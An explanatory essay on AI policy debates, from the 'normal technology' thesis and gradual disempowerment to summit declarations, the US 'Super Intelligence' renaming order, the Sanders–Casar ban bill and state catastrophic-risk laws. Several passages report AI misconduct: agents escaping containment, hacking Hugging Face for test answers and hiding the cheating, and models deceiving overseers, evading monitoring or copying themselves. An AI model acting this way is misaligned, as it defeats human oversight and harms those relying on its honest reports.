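In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. Their case depends on separating the invention of AI methods from the making of products, and both of these from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use them. Methods can improve very quickly, but product development and adoption move only as fast as managers, regulators and people's habits allow.

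Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. They had examined about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

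Those figures predate AI agents that can complete a day's programming on their own, so they are a poor guide to how quickly AI is being adopted now. American productivity and employment figures for 2026 still fit a slow transformation better than a sudden one. AI laboratories, which have largely automated their coding, are the obvious exception, but code is unusually easy to test, and a laboratory can change how its programmers work without a regulator's approval.

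Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, which aim to limit who has dangerous capabilities, for example by restricting who may modify a model. They prefer "resilience", a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also want governments to strengthen safety nets, improve the electricity grid, teach people to use AI, and consider taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. Apart from the tax, much of this resembles Fourth Industrial Revolution policy.

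The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. It also rejects their view that people can control advanced machines without giving them the right goals.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against attackers. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new model, but a criminal only needs access to it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, but argue that society can defend itself in other ways. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and issued better patches, and nobody restricted access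 to computers. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not an attacker had used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that competitors can match the leading models within months, so restrictions gain little time. But when they discuss testing models before release, they concede that a few months may help if defenders use them. They also concede that resilience needs a government that can pass laws, fund local defences and coordinate its agencies, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. That is a good reason to improve ordinary government, but also to be nervous about a strategy that depends on it.

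The phrase "normal technology" has spread. Narayanan condensed the argument for a policy audience in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides that the World Bank hosts. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thought the phrase could become a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" and expected people to misread it. The reviewer noted that the case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs. An official who knows only the phrase might easily think the argument opposes those laws too.

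### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a slow transformation could still end in disaster. It first observes that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well. One reason is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The other, which is easier to overlook, is that these systems cannot work without people. Customers can buy coffee with their wages, which they earn because somebody needs their labour.

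If AI did most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would need people less. Strikes would lose their force, and consumers would have less to spend. A state that raised most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and obtain laws that made them richer still. A firm or country that kept people in charge out of principle would fall behind competitors that did not.

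People could lose their influence over society without any machine plotting against them. In the milder version, they stay comfortable but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential risk because the loss of influence could be permanent and might even lead to extinction. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it.

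They also explain why the Industrial Revolution may be a misleading guide. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do harder ones. AI may compete with people across almost all mental work, leaving them no harder tasks to move to. This remains a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60 percent and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. The lower share reported for 2026 counts only employees' pay and benefits.

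Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind leave out conflict, with each change reinforcing the next while people watch. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party controls companies more tightly, so people seem unlikely to lose power in the same way everywhere.

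Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", whom it has pushed aside. The paper's main idea is a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity rather than by the technology itself. If enough people act on the forecast, they may speed up, redirect or stop the technology, so predicting the singularity could keep it from happening.

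This is a useful correction, but people who resist do not always succeed. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had only short-lived effects. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some resistance, but think competition between companies and between states will gradually weaken it. Jedlička gives no general way to tell when resistance would withstand that competition. The paper also does not specify how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, except that it must have enough institutional force to redirect AI.

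### One comparison, opposite policies

Politicians and religious leaders have been less careful in comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He spoke of "a new industrial revolution", comparable to the steam engine or Bessemer steel, and warned that it would never happen if too much regulation discouraged innovators from taking risks. He also promised that AI would make workers more productive and raise their wages.

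The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, forecast an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and listed more than 90 federal measures. Many would remove rules or speed up permits for data centres and power lines. Officials also planned retraining, research on AI's effects on jobs, and tests of the most capable models for national security risks.

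In May 2025, the newly elected Pope Leo XIV explained his choice of name to the cardinals. Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, a letter that defended both private property and workers' rights to fair wages and to organise. Leo XIV said the world now faced "another industrial revolution", and that AI posed new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour.

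Vance and Leo both drew on real history. Steam and steel made Britain and the United States rich, but workers endured dreadful conditions until unions and laws improved them. Vance was concerned that a new revolution might not arrive, and Leo that it might arrive without protection for workers. The historical comparison doesn't show which danger is greater. A government could address both by approving power stations quickly and strengthening unions, but the Action Plan did only the first.

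### Four declarations

The change of emphasis is clearest in international summits, because governments agreed on a text each time. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a leaders' declaration and a longer statement by ministers. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the Paris statement.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
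|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | 57 to 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund, including the US and China |
| Notable absences | Russia and most developing countries | China | US and UK | South Africa and Nigeria |
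| Hazards named | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation, bias | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades oversight or copies itself | Threats to information integrity, market concentration, inequality | Demand for energy and natural resources; unspecified "security aspects" |
| Economy and development | Public services, clean energy, help for developing countries | Small firms, retraining, energy use, shared benefits | Jobs, energy, open models, digital divides | Skills, access to computing, adoption, science |
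| Commitments | Shared research, national policies based on risk, another summit | Cooperation between safety institutes, proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Studies of jobs and energy, a public-interest AI platform, UN talks | Voluntary charters, guides and shared resources |
| Uses of "risk" | 18 | Leaders 4, ministers 22 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows how often "risk", "risks" and "risk-based" appear in the body of each text, excluding headings, lists of signatories and the Seoul leaders' short annex on scientific cooperation. The Bletchley declaration is longer than the Paris and New Delhi texts, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference in counts.

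The numbers of signatories vary by source and date. The Paris list on Digital Watch has 57 countries if Estonia, which appears twice, is counted once. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave 61. Governments continued to sign the New Delhi text after the summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91 countries and organisations.

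The counts do not fall steadily. In Seoul the leaders made innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety, but this wider agenda had not yet weakened the safety agenda. Their ministers were more specific about severe dangers than anyone had been at Bletchley. They described models that might deceive their overseers, copy themselves without permission or help terrorists make biological weapons. They also planned to propose, before the Paris summit, thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards.

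The Paris statement sets no thresholds. It uses the word "risks" only once, about the integrity of information, though its signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety. They said they had discussed AI and energy at a summit for the first time, and they promised a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Britain declined to sign, saying the text did too little to clarify global governance or address the harder questions of national security. The United States also declined, after Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech.

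The New Delhi declaration also does not mention the older, less dramatic concerns of bias, privacy and human rights, all of which the governments at Bletchley had named. All four texts were statements of intent that no court could enforce, but the New Delhi text repeatedly describes its own initiatives as voluntary. The United States endorsed it after refusing to endorse the Paris statement.

### New institutes and a UN panel

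Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change, but the government narrowed its public description of that work to threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change moved the institute away from many of the social questions raised in the Paris statement.

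The American change was more openly political. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to be industry's main contact in government and to oppose burdensome foreign rules. It would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and would now also assess foreign AI systems.

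Neither institute became a body for managing social change. Although one had "security" in its name and the other "innovation", both still tested powerful models for some of the same dangers.

The United Nations took on more of the broad agenda. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as member states had promised the year before. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it may not prescribe policy or cover military uses. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

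Every member state can take part in the dialogue, which the panel's findings are meant to inform. The panel's 40 experts do not represent governments. Neither body has the power to inspect a laboratory. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, has rejected central international control of AI. In February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the panel's members, which passed by 117 votes to 2.

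### Wages, dividends and electricity

Once governments describe AI as a change in society, they have to consider who pays for it, and companies have offered many answers. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the market value of large American companies and on private land, with the proceeds shared among all adults. He estimated that it might pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming companies and land roughly doubled in value.

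In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy options sorted by how severe the disruption from AI might be. It suggested training grants and faster energy permits for almost any scenario, taxes on computing or AI output if job losses were moderate, and national wealth funds with stakes in AI if change came very fast. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposed a public wealth fund, along with trials of a 32-hour working week at full pay. It presented these ideas as preparation for superintelligence, although social reforms of this kind are usually framed as responses to the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

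A wealth fund and a tax distribute money but don't settle who makes decisions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, they could even make matters worse, because a government that lived off AI profits would depend less on its citizens' work. A fund that gave people votes as well as dividends might avoid this. The companies also have an interest in discussing how to divide future profits, because doing so takes for granted that they will be allowed to make them.

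Politicians' proposals vary more. Shortly before becoming president of South Korea, Lee Jae Myung suggested that the public might own 30 percent of a future Korean rival to the chip company Nvidia. His government later set up a 150 trillion won fund for AI, chips and other industries, which mainly invests in companies rather than paying citizens. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 to make large employers report layoffs due to AI. Such reporting would cost little and improve the poor evidence on which all these plans depend. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

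Concern about electricity has influenced voters more than any of these issues. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that in November 2026 voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centre development. She also cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Technology companies had anticipated this opposition, and in March 2026 several signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres need so that households would not have to.

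The votes are binding decisions about AI's physical expansion, which none of the four summits produced. They are also examples of the organised resistance that Jedlička accuses other writers of ignoring. But the votes may not reflect views about AI, since people may oppose a data centre because of its noise, its water use or their electricity bills. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so a 98 percent success rate does not represent opinion across the country.

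In a Senate speech after the midterms, Sanders called the results "an unmistakable message" to Congress and treated them as a mandate to go much further, with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Giella reports that he also warned about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being. The speech shows how a politician can use several framings to gather support for a remedy that comes from only one of them. This strategy may also fail because its supporters have different concerns. A town that has kept out a data centre may feel that it has solved its problem, and the company can build elsewhere.

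### Did the wider agenda help?

Supporters of the wider agenda can point to greater participation. Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, and India's summit was the first of the four in the global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. A country with no AI laboratory has little to contribute to a discussion of how to test the most capable models, but a good deal to say about who can afford computing power, whose languages the models handle well and what happens to call-centre jobs.

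Supporters also say that a broader discussion brings in present harms. This was partly true in Paris, where jobs, energy and market concentration all received more attention than at Bletchley. But in New Delhi, the signatories discussed skills and access to AI without mentioning unemployment or what AI might do to the people who use it. They named fewer present harms than the governments at Bletchley, whom critics had accused of neglecting the present for the sake of science fiction.

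The complaint that summits have become trade fairs has some merit. On the eve of the Paris meeting, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The New Delhi summit ended with what Nolan calls a "$200 billion boost". Investment is a legitimate aim, and poorer countries need it more than rich ones. But a host who wants companies to announce data centres has a reason to keep awkward questions about those companies off the programme.

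Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to do more about both security risks and economic disruption.

It is less clear that work on severe risks suffered outside the summits. The British institute continued to test leading models for dangerous abilities, and an international panel of scientists published its second report on AI safety shortly before the New Delhi summit. The clearest loss is the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. They had given themselves a deadline for the difficult task of setting them, but the next summit's statement did not mention it.

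In May 2024, six months before Americans re-elected Trump, the leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" and had set innovation and inclusivity beside safety. The new topics therefore cannot be his doing, and they probably reflect what the French and Korean hosts and developing countries wanted to discuss.

The shift away from a focus on severe risk came later, and politics explains it better. Three weeks before the Paris summit, on his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order. That same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost, which strengthened the case of those who thought caution meant losing a race. In Paris, Vance warned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian states.

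Britain is a harder case, because its government changed in July 2024 and the new ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. By January 2025 they were putting growth first, in a plan for data centres and faster adoption of AI. Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit for the previous government, wrote the plan. His role in both suggests that a country can move from one framing to the other without replacing its advisers, when ministers decide they need growth.

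## Superintelligence becomes an official and legal term

While international summits were paying less attention to severe risks, American politicians began using the word "superintelligence" in official texts. They gave it two incompatible meanings. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that defines artificial superintelligence as a machine that outperforms people or could overpower them, and under which people could go to prison for building one. Six days later, President Trump signed an order that uses "Super Intelligence" to mean almost any AI system and has the government promote it.

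### What a definition does

A word in a statute means whatever the legislature defines it to mean. In 2022 a California appeals court ruled in *Almond Alliance v. Fish and Game Commission* that the state could protect bumblebees as fish, because the state's wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates.

A law's definitions determine what it covers, and its other clauses determine what people must do and what happens if they refuse. How strict the law is therefore need not depend on how alarming its terms sound.

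### The renaming order

The opening rationale of Executive Order 14434, as Giella quotes it, states that today's leading systems do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". It says they help people be more creative and achieve things in science and medicine that used to be impossible, and so represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

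The next clause requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the government will no longer recognise the old terms where the rule applies. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the instruction applies only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", so an agency must still use the old term wherever a statute requires it.

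The order takes its definition of artificial intelligence from section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which describes a machine-based system that can pursue objectives people have set and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition covers thousands of modest systems, such as spam filters and programs that suggest films, although the reasons given for the order concern the most advanced ones.

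The definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger act, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The larger act was that year's defence bill, which Trump had vetoed for unrelated reasons before Congress overrode him.

The definition refers to objectives that people have set, which fits poorly with Bostrom's sense of "superintelligence". He worried most about a machine pursuing a goal its makers never intended, and a very literal reading might exclude that machine. A court would probably include it, since people would still have given it some initial objective, but the 2020 definition was clearly not written with runaway machines in mind.

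### Sixty days to write a definition

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. According to Dickey, the proposal had to include language for Congress to enact, possible changes to the laws that now refer to AI, and any further steps the president should take. The deadline was 28 November, but it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. He did not have to publish the proposal, and Giella, writing eight days after the deadline, still gave the borrowed definition as the term's official meaning.

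A new definition could matter much more than the new name. Wiley names several laws that it might affect, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws authorising AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in a research programme with "Super Intelligence", and defined that as only the most capable general-purpose systems, a laboratory training a small program to find tumours in scans might no longer qualify for a grant. If Congress kept the old definition under the new name, the laboratory's eligibility would not change.

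Wiley expects the proposal to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He spoke about economic growth, model testing and cybersecurity, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. The speech is a good guide to the administration's aims for AI, but it gives little indication of how Kratsios would distinguish SI from other software.

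### Agencies, California and Congress

Giella found that officials had mostly complied, though some pages still used "AI" alongside the new term. On its website, the State Department calls Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times on the same page. The Department of Energy announced research awards for Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications.

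New bodies have adopted the term more easily than existing ones. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has since issued compliance guidance to companies.

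On 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Like Trump's order, Newsom's regulates the words officials use and does not regulate AI companies.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted on 1 December that Congress would not comply either. He guaranteed that from 2027 it would not call AI "SI" except when referring to a leading language model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it, though he cannot control how the other 534 members speak. His exception reserves the term for the kind of system that people had in mind before the order.

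Six technology leaders signed an accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title on the day of the order, although the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and uses it for something more advanced than its current products. Trump has said that people who still use the term "artificial intelligence" are "the enemy".

Using two terms could cause practical problems. Dickey points out that companies may see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and suppliers' questionnaires still refer to "AI". Suppose an agency asks an office furniture supplier whether it uses SI. The manager, who has read about superintelligence in the newspaper, wrongly answers no, even though the company sorts its invoices with software that meets the federal definition.

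### Does the old meaning need its own word?

According to Stanciuc, the White House argues that the term "artificial intelligence" implies the tools merely copy human thinking. The complaint is reasonable, since John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop and nobody would choose it for today's systems. By reusing the existing definition, the administration avoided the legal confusion that a hurried new one could have caused.

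Critics object that "superintelligence" was already in use. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the rebranding as an attempt to rename AI with an existing term of art. If the word covers everything from chatbots to spam filters, people who fear a machine far beyond human ability lose the ordinary name for it, and their calls to ban superintelligence may be mistaken for calls to ban everyday software such as spellcheckers.

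President Trump's comments on the name in early December showed the confusion. He said of the technology, "Sometimes it might be too super." The remark makes sense as a worry about superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, but little sense as a worry about a system that suggests films.

The loss is limited, since people can still say "artificial superintelligence", "loss of control" or "AI smarter than any human", and legislators can define whatever term they choose. The renaming is more likely to harm public debate, where people rarely define their terms, than to prevent anyone from writing a law.

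### From a petition to a bill

On 22 October 2025, almost a year before the renaming, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

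The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This was a firmer demand than that of the 2023 extinction statement, which had asked only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a priority. Unlike the pause proposed in an open letter that year, the prohibition was not limited to six months. But the signatories did not specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or what share of the public had to approve.

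Five months later, in March 2026, a draft bill quoted the statement's demand among its reasons for stopping construction of new AI data centres (Senate Legislative Counsel, 2026). Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the bill. The demand appears in the findings, which explain why Congress is acting but impose no obligations. The operative clauses dealt with buildings and chips, so the superintelligence warning supported a measure that people worried about electricity prices might also want.

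The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act put the prohibition itself in its operative text. When Sanders announced the bill in early September, he referred to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Earlier advocates of a ban had lacked a recent incident to cite.

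The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Under its definition, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system qualifies if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

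An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a broader test, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or could easily be modified to do so. It also counted overthrowing or undermining the US government as a way of disempowering humanity. Replacing "a broad range" with "most" would exclude a system that does a dozen kinds of office work well but fails at many others.

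Neither version specifies which humans to compare the machine with. Bostrom's definition refers to the best human minds. If a court chose an average adult, a prosecutor could argue that leading models already exceed human performance at most written tasks. If it chose specialists in each field, the same models would fall short in many areas, including some of the office work Epoch tested them on.

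The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, which it defines by the computing used to train them (at least 10^25 operations) rather than by this comparison. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, submit plans before development, and obtain approval before public release. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

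The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Casar also drew attention to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving people, modifying one's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call describes the bill as banning systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because researchers have observed current models deceiving people in tests, so a ban on deceptive systems might affect products that millions of people use.

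### The bill's prospects

The bill had no number when Roll Call reported its launch on 23 September. In the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for a "more measured approach".

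In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a milder bill on superintelligence, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a federal programme to test advanced systems, including for signs of artificial superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on 29 September, and Legisletter records no floor debate since.

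Sanders and Casar's bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. They would then have to reintroduce it and find a committee willing to consider it. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill is therefore very unlikely to become law in 2027. Parts of it may do better, since a legislator could move its requirement for approval before release into another bill without the permanent ban.

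### Pacing AI development

Other people with similar fears want to control the speed of development but have not asked for a permanent ban. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could agree to slow down. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, for example, each would want a way to check how the other was using its chips.

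In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out possible legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under his proposals, leading laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A laboratory that had developed a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

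The proposed wait is meant to guard against Good's intelligence explosion. A regulator would have to decide only whether a model was much stronger than the last one and whether the laboratory was using it to build another, not whether it was superintelligent. Both questions are open to dispute, but inspectors could answer them with test results and the laboratory's records.

The 90-day wait would matter most if development were very fast. It would add little to a two-year release cycle, but it would about double the time between generations for a laboratory that could build a successor in three months.

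David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when companies steer regulation towards their own interests and away from the public's. Sacks has a point about fixed costs, because a company with billions in revenue can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new rival can. Anthropic would also help write rules that its competitors must follow.

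But Anthropic would bear the costs too, and the wait would most hurt whichever laboratory was ahead. Rivals would have two or three months to catch up, which would be an odd request from a market leader acting purely out of self-interest. Legislators could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and letting a public body choose the evaluators. The charge is a good reason to examine those details, but it does not show whether the risk is real.

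### European law and systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act regulates powerful models without making "superintelligence" a legal category. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term familiar from banking. Systemic risks are those from the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

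A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, regardless of how it compares with people. The law presumes this when training used more than 10^25 operations, though a company may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users. Companies must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

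The introduction to the Act lists possible dangers, including models copying themselves, training other models and escaping human control. These ideas come from the literature on superintelligence, but a company has the same duties whether or not its staff believe in an intelligence explosion.

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 came from a different debate, about how to balance innovation against rights and safety. Onur Bakiner (2023), in *Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law*, examined 302 responses to the draft and found competing visions of AI. Companies, campaign groups and public bodies disagreed about that balance, and the draft made room for several of their aims.

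The consultation closed more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. Warnings about superintelligence are more likely to have influenced the later rules on systemic risk, though ChatGPT's popularity alone gave legislators a reason to regulate such models.

### California and New York count the dead

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Newsom signed exactly a year before Trump's renaming order, uses the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a leading model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take a particular form:

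- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item is the danger Bostrom wrote about, though the model need not be superintelligent. A fairly unintelligent program would qualify if it escaped control and caused $2 billion of damage, but no model would qualify without causing harm, however intelligent it was.

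The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

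SB 53 followed an earlier, stricter California bill sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement warning about extinction. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written the vetoed bill, then wrote SB 53. The warnings helped put catastrophic risk before the legislature, but the veto and the experts' report shaped the rules that passed.

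The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

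New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

### Testing the definitions on one model

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue builds a model that beats most experts at programming, mathematics and chemistry. The model writes about as well as a professional but is worse than an ordinary employee at managing a long project or noticing that a customer is upset. Many people would call it extremely capable, but few would call it superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

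The company can estimate the computing used in training by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. The total is 3 × 10^26 operations for a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, 3.6 × 10^25 for 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and 6 × 10^24 for 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The table shows which texts would cover the model at each of these sizes if its abilities were the same.

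| Text | 3 × 10^26 operations | 3.6 × 10^25 operations | 6 × 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US renaming order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2025 statement | No | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar's permanent ban | Disputable | Disputable | Disputable |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Yes | Yes | No |
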